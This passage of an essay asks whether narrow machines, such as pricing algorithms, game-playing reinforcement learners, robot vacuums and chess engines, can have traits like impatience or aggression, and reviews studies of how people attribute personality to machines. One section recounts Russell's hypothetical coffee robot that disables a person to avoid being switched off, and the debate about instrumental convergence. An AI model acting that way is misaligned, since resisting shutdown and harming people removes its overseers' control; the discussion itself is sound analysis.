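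A better reason not to call a setting a trait is that it can be easy to change. If Ana could become patient by rolling a button under her thumb, her friends would say that she was in a certain mode today, and would not expect it to last. By this standard, Tesla's profiles are poor candidates for traits of the car. The software stores the chosen profile with the driver's other preferences, so when two people share a Tesla, it may drive more aggressively for one than for the other. Calling the car impatient then mostly gives information about the person driving it.

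Waymo's assertiveness is a better candidate, because passengers cannot switch it off and every car in the fleet shares it. But it lasts only until the company changes the software, so it belongs more to a version of the software than to any particular car.

The pricing algorithms come closest to having a trait, which is surprising because their patience began as a single number, the discount factor. That number appears only in the rule for updating estimates. Once an algorithm stops learning, it picks the price with the highest estimate, so changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 would do nothing. To make the algorithm less patient, someone would have to retrain it. The training setting has become a lasting disposition of the finished policy, though one that shows only in pricing.

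The distinction between traits and settings holds up as a matter of degree, and it depends on how hard the tendency is to change, not on who chose it. Who chose it matters more for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. In August 2026, police stopped a Tesla doing 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and the driver blamed the car. According to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*, the police answered that he was still legally responsible for how it drove. When police stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn, there was nobody in it to blame and they could not write a ticket, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Seemingly Go Off The Rails In San Francisco*.

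## Whether a narrow system can be aggressive or dominant

Even a very simple machine can appear to attack things, and it is not always clear what should count as an attack. Aggression may therefore be no easier to find in a machine than impatience, even though an observer can count apparent attacks.

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined carts with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives its motor. In vehicle 2a, each sensor drives the motor on its own side, while in vehicle 2b, each drives the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light. The left wheel of 2a then turns faster than the right, and the cart veers right, away from the lamp. In 2b the right wheel turns faster, so the cart turns towards the lamp, speeds up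 as the light gets stronger, and crashes into it. Braitenberg writes, as quoted in notes from the University of Sussex, that you would call 2a a coward and that 2b is "AGGRESSIVE, obviously".

He meant this partly as a warning, since he also reminds readers that the vehicles contain only what people put there. Cases that the names do not fit are easy to find. If the lamp is straight ahead, both sensors give the same reading and the "coward" may drive straight into it. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a student exercise, describes robots with a variant of 2b's wiring as "attracted to light". Someone who thinks the cart hates lamps and someone who thinks it loves them would predict the same path. The exercise also quotes Braitenberg's view that people analysing a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

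Calling 2b "aggressive" is mildly useful, because we then know to keep lamps out of its way. But the description fails Bennett's unity condition, since one rule about wheels and light covers everything the cart does. The cart also gains nothing from hitting a lamp, and would keep doing it even if every crash damaged its motors. The word would better fit a machine that attacked when it benefited from attacking, without anyone having built it to attack.

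### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

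Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired while both agents were in the game. This measure counts misses as well as hits, so poor aim doesn't lower an agent's score. It also counts some shots chosen at random. Even late in training, agents picked one action in ten at random from a list of eight, so an agent with no tendency to attack would still have fired about once every 80 steps.

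After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more in worlds where apples grew back slowly and in worlds where a hit removed the rival for longer. A simplified example shows why. Suppose one apple appears every ten steps and two agents share them equally, so each collects 0.05 apples per step. An agent that spends ten steps hunting its rival misses half an apple. If a hit removes the rival for 50 steps, the attacker gains the rival's share, which is 2.5 apples. If the rival is gone for only 5 steps, the attacker gains 0.25 apples, less than the half apple it missed. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing the rival.

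In Gathering, more patient agents attacked more often, although people tend to associate aggression with impatience. The more patient agents were those with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight. Leibo and colleagues think they attacked more because an attack brings its reward late. In the example with a 50-step absence, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the missed apples worth 0.48 and the extra ones 1.79, so the agent gains more than it loses by attacking. At 0.9, the missed apples are worth 0.33 and the extra ones only 0.17, so the less patient agent leaves its rival alone.

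By contrast, the patient algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' pricing study competed less, because the gain from competing came early. We therefore cannot predict from a system's patience whether it will be aggressive unless we also know how soon aggression would bring a gain.

The effect of an agent's neural network size also depended on the game. Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Leibo and colleagues also tested Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Hunting together is the harder skill in that game, and agents with larger networks did it more.

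| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger network | More | Less |
| More stored experience to learn from | Fewer | Less |

The last row has a similar explanation. Extra experience in Gathering helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it.

Psychologists have suggested that trust, emotion and concern for others affect whether people cooperate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to these, and propose that the model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

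The paper also uses "greed" and "fear" as technical terms. A game involves greed if exploiting a cooperative partner yields a higher reward than cooperating with it, and fear if fighting back yields a higher reward than being exploited. Gathering often involved both, since an agent that never fires may lose most of the apples to one that does. Both terms describe the game's payoffs rather than the agents playing it.

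### How the story reached the public

Many readers first heard of the experiment through headlines about aggressive AI. ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind Has Learned to Become Highly Aggressive in Stressful Situations* reported that DeepMind's system turns aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". HuffPost's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* promised insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

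The phrase "highly aggressive" comes from the paper, where it describes policies that fire often, but the idea that the agents were under stress does not. Each agent trained in a world where apples grew back at a fixed rate, and the researchers compared agents from different worlds. They did not test whether one agent changes its behaviour when food runs short, yet ScienceAlert describes agents that were peaceful until the apples began to dwindle and then turned on each other. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) may have encouraged this mistake in DeepMind's own announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, by writing that agents learn to attack "as the number of apples is reduced", which is easy to read as a description of a single game.

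ScienceAlert also reported that "greed" set in as the agents became more complex, although the paper uses the term for a property of the game, not of the agents. The article left out the finding that larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack. Despite its title, TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive* reported both results and explained why they differed. It also quoted Leibo as saying that the agents had no short-term memory and could not work out each other's intentions. Two agents that kept shooting each other might have looked vengeful, but without short-term memory they could not remember being shot.

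Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, thought the experiment showed nothing, since an agent that is allowed to shoot will shoot if shooting helps it win. He added that it would not shoot out of reflex, fear or fun. He is probably right about fear and fun, but "reflex" is a reasonable description of a network that responds to what is in front of it without planning. It was also not obvious beforehand that patient agents would attack more. Fortune (2017) made a better objection, that real people are not consistently rational, so the results may not explain much about human conflict.

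Loukides advised against giving AI agents guns if we don't want them to shoot, but an agent can have a gun and not use it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to play Gathering. Ten copies of a program played together, and the language model then revised the code. Some models were given only the average reward, while others were also given figures for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace (how many agents were in the game at a time). In the code Gallego inspected, the programs written with the fuller feedback divided the orchard into territories and never attacked, while those written with only the reward had elaborate combat rules that wasted moves.

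Peace did not lower the programs' scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they collected 4.59 apples per step with the fuller feedback and 4.58 without it. However, the language models had to maximise the average reward of ten identical copies, so shooting a copy was unlikely to help. In contrast, each of Leibo's agents learned for itself and could gain at the other's expense.

### Six agents and a pecking order

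Attacking a rival is different from dominating it. Two agents that keep removing each other from the game Gathering are aggressive, but neither is dominant. In a 1993 review of how biologists use the word "dominance", Carlos Drews defined it as a pattern in repeated contests between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other gives way instead of escalating.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for this pattern in groups of six agents playing Chicken. In this game, two players each choose *hawk* or *dove*, with these rewards for the first player:

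| First player's choice | Partner plays dove | Partner plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | −2 |
| Hawk | 5 | −10 |

In each episode, the software paired the agents at random and every pair played one round. Each agent received only a number identifying its opponent. The agents had separate networks, and each learned to increase its own reward.

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness in their rounds together exceeds the other's by more than 0.55. An agent that plays hawk 90% of the time therefore dominates a partner that does so 10% of the time. If both play hawk 90% of the time, both are very aggressive but neither is dominant.

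Agents without settled roles do badly at this game. If a partner plays hawk with probability *p*, an agent can expect the following:

dove: −2*p*

hawk: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*

Hawk and dove have equal expected payoffs when *p* = 5/13, or about 0.38. If both agents play hawk with that probability, neither can gain by changing its own play, and each averages −10/13, or about −0.77, per round. If one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, they get 5 and −2, an average of 1.5.

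Settled roles are much better for the pair but worse for the subordinate, which gets −2 instead of −0.77. Switching to hawk would not help it, because playing hawk against a hawk would bring it −10. Taking turns would give each agent 1.5 on average, but these agents cannot take turns because they have no information about the previous round.

The arrangement without settled roles is also unstable. Suppose one agent happens to play hawk half the time. Its partner gets −1 on average from dove and −2.5 from hawk, so it learns to play dove more often. This makes hawk more rewarding for the first agent, so a small chance difference in how the two agents play can grow into a lasting one.

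Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six agents, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. Chance seems to have determined the rankings. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and we would expect 300 random rankings to include about 245 different ones.

Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. If each pair had settled its roles independently, as if by coin toss, about 98% of the hierarchies would have contained one. Six agents form 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 possible hierarchies, and all but 720 of them contain a cycle. What an agent learned with one partner must therefore have affected its outcomes with others. Each agent used one network against all its partners, so learning to play hawk against one may have made it more likely to play hawk against the rest. Biologists call a similar effect in animals the *winner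 effect*.

Dominance also depended on the agents recognising one another. In another test, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. The more often they did this, the smaller the difference in aggressiveness between partners became. If dominance were only a general readiness to play hawk, hiding the opponent's identity would not have had this effect.

### Passing the hierarchy on

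In another experiment, Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into a group of untrained ones, which took the numbers of the missing agents. With only two trained agents present, the four newcomers reproduced the old relationships among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This may happen because newcomers carry habits from their games with experienced agents into their games with each other. For example, an experienced agent that used to rank below number 1 and above number 3 plays dove against the newcomer with number 1 and hawk against the newcomer with number 3. The first newcomer learns to play hawk, and the second learns to play dove. If two experienced agents come from random places in the ranking, at least one will fall between a given pair of newcomers half the time. If the newcomers get those relationships right and guess the others,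 they will be right 75% of the time on average, which is close to the result.

Rachum and colleagues say that dominant agents "enforce" the hierarchy by "punishing" those who disobey. A subordinate that plays hawk usually ends up with −10, just as if its partner had punished it. But the partner cannot be responding to the disobedience, because both agents choose at the same time and the partner would have played hawk anyway. "Punish" is therefore a good description of the effect on the subordinate but a poor description of what the dominant agent is doing.

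The paper also compares the agents with hens and mice. Groups of four hens tended to keep their ranks over two days, as the agents did during training. In groups of twelve mice and groups of twelve agents, the top and bottom ranks were least likely to be part of a cycle. The comparison with mice is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to match the mice as closely as possible.

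### A relation, a trait or a motive

Calling one of these agents "dominant" could mean that it dominates a particular partner, that it tends to behave dominantly towards others, or that it wants to dominate. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Rachum and colleagues clearly found a dominance relation. The same agent consistently wins and the other gives way, which fits Drews's definition without any assumption about feelings. But a relation between two agents is not a trait of one of them. If the top-ranked agents from six different groups met, they would all start by playing hawk and each would get −10, so all six would be aggressive but none would be dominant.

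Some biologists have had similar doubts about animals. *Agonism and dominance in nestling birds* cites a 1970s suggestion that the essential feature of a dominance relationship may be one animal's submissiveness, not the other's aggressiveness. The paper also uses Irwin Bernstein's list, which separates true dominance from other reasons an animal may keep winning. The animal may be on its own territory, it may be larger, or earlier fights may have trained it to win. The Chicken players have no territories or bodies, but they seem to combine true dominance, which depends on knowing the partner, with the effects of training.

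Those effects come closer to a trait. A top-ranked agent plays hawk against all five partners, so "aggressive" is a fair summary of its behaviour within its group. A middle-ranked agent plays hawk against some partners and dove against others, much like the people in Mischel's example whose aggression depends on who has power over whom. A list of the partners such an agent dominates is more informative than an aggressiveness score of 0.6.

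Leibo's agents are better candidates for having a trait because aggressiveness belongs to their policies, and some policies are more aggressive than others. A tester could put agents trained in poor and rich worlds into the same set of new worlds, with the same range of rivals, and see whether the ones from poor worlds still fire more. If they do, calling them "aggressive" would add information that a description of their present surroundings would leave out. The trait would still be limited to Gathering, just as a chess program's impatience is limited to chess.

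Neither study shows much sign of a motive to dominate. Leibo and colleagues came close to running the test that Kenton and colleagues use to tell goals from means. When apples were so plentiful that removing a rival brought no extra ones, agents did not learn to attack. This suggests that they attacked in other settings to collect more apples, not to beat anyone. In Chicken, playing hawk against a dove earns more points than playing dove. An agent that wanted rank for its own sake would give up points to get it, and nobody has shown that these agents would.

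### Whether machines lack a drive to dominate

Some scientists think it is a mistake to expect a desire to dominate in any machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and does not supply the goal. In his view, people have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A machine that people designed need not have that desire. In a remark quoted at the start of his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he complains that stories about AI disasters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. McCarthy similarly thought human motives have many accidental features that programmers would not want to copy.

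In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and computer scientist Yann LeCun also argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

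The animals do show that intelligence and dominance do not always occur together. But the male elephants fight because winning gets them something, and Leibo's agents attack for the same reason when apples are scarce, even though they have no testosterone and natural selection did not shape them. The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that an aggressive program wants to dominate, but it does not show that the program will behave peacefully.

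*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 10% chance that the person will intervene. Leaving the person alone earns an expected 0.9 points and pressing the button earns 1, so the best policy is to press it, and the robot needs no hatred or desire for power to do so.

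LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. If the designer deducts 5 points for pressing the button, pressing is worth −4 and the robot leaves the person alone. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, so it would rarely be the best plan. Russell replied that he was only showing that such behaviour can be optimal without anyone building in a drive to dominate. Russell is right, and a penalty for pressing the button does not refute his point. LeCun and Zador were arguing about how often the behaviour would occur. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout similarly complains that the participants should have debated how likely a system is to find power useful or learn to seek it.

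In Gathering, agents learned to attack in some worlds and not in others, and both scarcity and the length of a rival's absence affected whether they did. We can't tell from this how often an office robot would learn to push people aside, but it does show which conditions a designer should examine. For example, a delivery robot that competes for one lift has more to gain from blocking others than a robot with a lift to itself.

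LeCun also argued that behaviour a system adopts as a means is weaker than a built-in drive and goes away once it has served its purpose. His example is a robot that no longer has a reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. This is plausible for a system that keeps working out what would help it, but less safe to assume of a policy that has stopped learning. An agent that learned to shoot its rivals when apples were scarce might keep shooting them when apples are plentiful, because its training fixed the habit and nothing now corrects it. To an observer, this agent might seem more driven to dominate than one that attacks only when attacking helps it.

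Another reply to Zador and LeCun is that AI systems do undergo natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks points out that they vary, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expects this competition to favour selfish and dominant systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich answer that the process looks more like domestication. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and often choose docile ones, so competition between breeders need not produce fierce animals. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they ever reproduced and competed without human control. Boudry argues again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that we should not expect this to happen.

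For narrow systems, domestication is the better comparison, since people decide which versions to keep. But people do not always choose docility. Breeders produced fighting cocks, and Stockfish's developers adopted a change meant to make the engine more aggressive, because the new version won more games.

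## What people's attributions of personality to machines show

Players, passengers and journalists call machines aggressive or impatient without testing them, and they often agree with one another. Their agreement might seem to be evidence that the machines have these traits. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1940s, and in the most famous experiment people described a film of moving geometric shapes rather than a machine.

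### A triangle that people call a bully

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They cut the shapes from cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures.

Thirty-four students were asked simply to write down what happened in a film of moving shapes. All but one described living things, mostly people, though two described birds. The exception wrote about shapes entering a rectangle, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

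Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. For the large triangle, 35 of the 36 used at least one word such as "aggressive", "quarrelsome", "bully" or "dominating". The students agreed closely about the triangle's character, but we do not know how many would have given it one without being asked. In the film, the large triangle hits the small one more often than it is hit, drives it backwards, and keeps hitting it after the small one has stopped moving. Even students who thought the other two shapes had provoked the fight usually described the large triangle as a bully.

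A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two still saw people, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and in another he was a man trying to rescue a woman.

Near-unanimous agreement about the triangle's character does not prove that the character is there, since a piece of cardboard has no temper. A trait is a lasting tendency, and the triangle has no tendencies outside the film, so "bully" summarises what it did but cannot be used to predict anything further. One could still argue, in Dennett's spirit, that the students had noticed a real pattern in the movements. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "chases" and "fight" to describe their film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated.

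Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a movement produce which impressions, and their experiment is good evidence about that. They were not testing whether the students were right.

### Computers that give orders

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a personality test, classed each as dominant or submissive, and paired them at random with one of two computers for a problem-solving exercise about surviving in a desert. The "dominant" computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first, while the "submissive" one used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. Both gave the same information, and neither was intelligent, since the researchers had written every response in advance.

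People rated the dominant computer as significantly more dominant and the submissive one as significantly more submissive, but did not rate either as friendlier or more competent overall. When the computer's personality matched their own, they rated it as friendlier and more competent, and were more satisfied with the session and with their own performance.

The users noticed a real difference, since one computer gave orders and the other did not. Nass and colleagues define dominance as self-confident, self-assertive, take-charge behaviour, and by that definition the computer that gave orders was arguably dominant during the session. Dominance in the biologists' sense would require users to give way to the computer, and the researchers did not report whether anyone did.

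The competence ratings are weaker evidence about the computer. Each computer gave everyone the same advice, but people whose personality matched the computer's rated it as more competent, so the ratings partly measured how well the user and the computer suited each other.

Moon and Nass (1996), in *How Real Are Computer Personalities*, judged whether computer personalities are "real" by whether people respond to them as they respond to human personalities. This is reasonable to measure, but it is an odd meaning of "real", since a film villain would also have a real personality if audiences hated him as they would hate a real person.

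People's responses may also change while the machine stays the same. In another experiment from the 1990s, Nass's team found that people were polite to computers. After a lesson from a computer, participants rated it 5.6 out of 10 if they answered on that computer, and 4.5 if they answered on an identical one next door. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this with 132 people instead of 20, and the average rating was 5.7 on both computers. She suggests that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them, but allows that her participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data.

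Nobody seems to have repeated the dominance experiment directly, but *Building Rapport with Extraverted and Introverted Agents* casts some doubt on its finding about similarity. People in that study who talked to an animated character did not report the most rapport when its level of extraversion was closest to their own. People also do not treat computers exactly like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer labelled "human" than one labelled "computer".

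### Calm and stubborn vacuum cleaners

People live with robot vacuum cleaners for years, so they see much more of these narrow systems' behavior than someone watching a short film would. Hendriks, Meerbeek and colleagues (2010), in *Robot Vacuum Cleaner Personality and Behavior*, cite earlier studies in which people gave names and genders to the Roomba, a popular model, and called it stubborn, silly, crazy, intelligent and dumb. "Intelligent" and "dumb" may describe different things the Roomba did, but they can't both be good descriptions of it as a whole.

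Hendriks and colleagues then tried to design a personality for a robot vacuum cleaner. They asked six people which of 30 characteristics they would like it to have, and all six wanted it to be calm, efficient and systematic. Actors acted out such a robot by crawling around, and the researchers turned their behaviour into movements, lights and sounds for a five-minute video. Of the 15 other people who watched it, 12 agreed that the robot was calm, 12 agreed that it was cooperative, and 14 gave it a gender.

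The "robot" in the video was a cardboard box moved by a Roomba that someone steered with a joystick, so it had no policy of its own that could have been calm or nervous. The viewers correctly recognised what the designers were trying to convey, as an audience recognises that an actor is playing a miser. The researchers also showed only one personality. Without a video of a nervous robot for comparison, we cannot tell whether people would call almost any slow-moving robot vacuum calm.

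People's impressions of a machine can also be a poor guide to how well it works. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How to Give Robot Vacuums a Personality*, people thought a rival that cleaned in straight lines was smarter than the Roomba, which moved in a partly random pattern, whether or not the rival cleaned better. The amount of dirt each one leaves behind is a better measure of how well it cleans.

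Not everyone who lives with a Roomba sees a character in it. In one study of households, only two people named the robot or talked to it, and the older children soon lost interest in it, with one calling it just a vacuum cleaner.

### Explaining what a robot does

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, asked about mental states instead of traits. They showed 106 people 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had two explanations below it, one mechanical and one mental. For example, iCub might be sorting cubes by colour, or it might want to keep one of them. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

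The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this is significantly above 0, but that is a very easy test to pass, because the average could be 0 only if every participant put the slider at the mechanical end in every story.

Average scores ranged from 10 to 78 across the stories, although every story showed the same robot, iCub, with the same facial expression. The stories were made up and some of the pictures were digitally edited, so the range must come from the situations or the wording of the explanations, not from differences in iCub's mind.

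The presence of people in the stories may have made answers more mental. In the published figures, the 13 stories with people average about 50, and the other 21 about 35. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary stories, but they cite an analysis of whether answers to the social stories rose and fell together, not whether those answers were more mental on average. The explanations also differed from story to story, so the people in the pictures may not be the cause.

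Participants had to choose between two supplied explanations, and someone who preferred the mental one may only have thought it was a better caption. The researchers would have had to ask another question to find out whether participants believed that iCub wanted the cube.

### Using a word and believing it

If a Roomba is running low on power and its owner says, "It wants to go back to its dock," she could mean at least four things. Philosophers' names for these meanings come from debates about whether the things that scientific theories describe really exist.

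| What the owner thinks | Position | What would show that she is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The robot really wants to recharge | Realism | The robot has no desires |
| The robot has no desires, but its low battery makes the sentence apt | Reductionism | The battery is full |
| The robot wants this in a story she is telling her child | Fictionalism | The story goes differently |
| She has no view about its mind, but assumes a desire in order to predict it | Instrumentalism | The robot goes somewhere else, so the assumption is no help |

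All four owners say the same words and expect the robot to do the same thing, but only the realist believes that it has a desire. People can say something without meaning it literally, but it is hard to see how they could believe it that way. If attributing a desire to a robot means believing that the robot has it, the other three owners attribute none. Many researchers use "attribute" more loosely, to cover anyone who explains a robot's behaviour by a desire. Either usage is acceptable, but a questionnaire that counts sentences measures only attribution in the looser sense. Heider and Simmel's students were most plausibly fictionalists, since they were telling a story about shapes they knew to be shapes.

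Noh (2023), in *Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI Domain*, asks what ordinary speakers mean when they use mental words for robots, and leaves open whether they are right. Noh considers three ways in which they might not be speaking literally:

- On the *technical view*, "the robot feels pain" means something like "its program makes it act as if it were in pain".
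- On the *habit view*, speakers are following social habits without thinking.
- On the *emotion view*, they are expressing their own sympathy for the robot.

Noh concludes that people use "believe", "know" and "decide" literally. Whether people said a robot "knew" something depended on what they understood about its abilities, which is one piece of evidence against the habit view. For emotion words, Noh accepts the emotion view. People were more willing to say a robot had feelings when the researchers described it as a companion for lonely people rather than as a shop assistant, and Noh thinks this is because people sympathised with the companion.

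The argument for the literal reading works by elimination, so it depends on having considered every plausible alternative. Make-believe does not fit easily under any of Noh's three views, yet it would explain why people choose different captions for different pictures of iCub. Noh's evidence against the idea that people use these words thoughtlessly does not rule out make-believe, because people can engage in make-believe thoughtfully.

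Noh does not discuss traits, but if Noh's conclusion is right, a word like "impatient" would be only partly literal when applied to a machine. A player who calls a chess engine impatient might literally mean that it decides to take early gains, while the suggestion that it is annoyed would express only how the player would feel in its place.

The speaker may also have no definite claim in mind. In a 2023 article summarised by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy raises the possibility that people's beliefs about AI are inconsistent and "semi-propositional", meaning roughly that people accept a form of words without having worked out what it claims. If so, the question of whether a player *really* believes that the engine is impatient may have no definite answer until someone makes the player choose.

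### Whether trait words help people predict

A trait word could be useful even if nobody took it literally. To test this, a study would have to compare how well people predict the machine's behavior when they use the word with how well others predict it from a plain description of what the machine does. None of the studies above made this comparison.

Hendriks and colleagues say that a designed personality helps users predict how a robot will respond, but they did not test this, and they leave the question of how well people understand the robot to future research. Abubshait and Wykowska (2020), in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, asked people how well they could predict the actions of the robot iCub. The answers measure how predictable the robot seemed, which may differ from how accurately people could predict it. The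 robotics researchers Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke wrote that they knew of no evidence that believing in a robot's mental states affects how well people predict its behavior. The belief may make no difference, or nobody may have tested whether it does.

The experiment would not be difficult. Suppose a chess engine takes a pawn offered as bait in 28 of 40 positions, replies within ten seconds in 10 of another 40, and launches an early attack in 30 of a third 40. We tell one group that the engine is impatient, tell another that it takes an offered pawn seven times in ten, and tell a third nothing. Everyone then predicts what the engine will do. If people always answer "yes" when what they heard suggests it, and otherwise guess at random, they would get these numbers right on average:

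| What the group hears | Takes the bait | Replies quickly | Attacks early |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is impatient" | 28 | 10 | 30 |
| "It takes an offered pawn seven times in ten" | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |

People given the trait word predict the engine's response to the bait no better than people given the plain description. The word helps them predict early attacks, which the plain description does not mention. But it makes their predictions of reply times worse than those of people told nothing, because they expect an impatient player to hurry and this engine does not. The two groups tie at 68 over all 120 predictions. A researcher who tested only attacks or only reply times would therefore misjudge how useful the word is overall.

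The outcome depends on whether the engine's habits go together as they do in an impatient person. A survey of what people call the engine would not reveal this, because it is a fact about the engine itself. A fair experiment would also have to choose the predictions before anyone knew which ones favoured the word "impatient".

### When an attribution is evidence

People's descriptions of a machine are evidence about it only if they would have described it differently had it been different. Suppose players call an engine aggressive 90% of the time if it would pass a careful test of aggression, and 30% of the time if it would fail. If the engine was equally likely to pass or fail, a player calling it aggressive raises the probability that it would pass from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If players call it aggressive 90% of the time in both cases, the probability stays at 50%.

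Most of the studies above report only one of the two percentages. We know that 35 of 36 students called the large triangle something like aggressive, but not how many would have said the same of a triangle that moved more gently. Nass and colleagues did compare two computers, and users could tell them apart. Their results therefore support trusting people's judgments about whether a computer gives orders, which can also be checked by reading the screen.

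People's answers can also depend on how the machine is described. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), some of the 470 participants watched a short video about language models. Everyone then rated how capable these models were of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and feeling love, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 among people whose video presented the models as companions, 2.80 among those whose video presented them as machines that predict words, and 2.89 among those who saw no video. Language models are not narrow systems, but there is no obvious reason why a description would influence people less when the machine plays chess. Headlines about "highly aggressive" game-playing agents may have had a similar effect. If a hundred people read the same headline and agree that the agents are aggressive, their agreement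 adds little evidence of aggression beyond the headline itself.

Studies like these help predict when people will be misled. A company that advertises its chatbot as a friend can expect customers to attribute more of a mind to it, and a manufacturer can expect its cleaning robot to look clever if it cleans in a tidy pattern.

People's impressions of a machine could become evidence about its behaviour if someone checked the two against each other. For instance, researchers could ask players who don't know the reputations of several engines to rate each one for impatience after twenty games, and then run the bait test. If the engines rated most impatient took the most bait, the ratings would be an easier substitute for the test, at least for engines of that kind. Psychologists have better reason to trust people's ratings of one another because they have often compared those ratings with behaviour.

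This would not work for irritation, because there is no separate test of it to compare the players' ratings with.

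## Whether generality makes the difference

A chatbot that hurries its users, skips steps in a recipe and cuts stories short seems a better candidate for impatience than an engine that grabs pawns. It is tempting to conclude that trait words fit general-purpose agents and not narrow systems. But general systems usually differ from chess engines in at least four ways, and any of them might be what makes the word fit:

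- They do many kinds of task.
- They plan towards goals over many steps.
- They learned from human writing.
- They have a model of themselves, meaning that they represent facts about what they are and how they behave.

Which systems can have traits such as impatience depends on which of these differences matters. Some chess engines already plan, so they would qualify if planning is the criterion. But if a system must learn from human writing, a robot that learned a thousand tasks without any text could not be impatient.

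### Traits as directions inside a language model

The best evidence that a machine can carry something like a trait from one task to another comes from language models. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, introduced *persona vectors*. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a trait.

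*Persona Matters* (2026) describes one way to find such a vector. Researchers write instructions that encourage a trait and others that encourage its opposite, then ask the model the same 20 questions under both. They keep only replies that another model scores at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for making sense. Then they average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other.

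Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they averaged (5, 2) in impatient replies and (1, 2) in patient ones, the persona vector would be (4, 0). Adding half of it, (2, 0), to the activations while the model writes should make any reply more impatient, and subtracting it should make the reply more patient. (Real layers have thousands of activations.)

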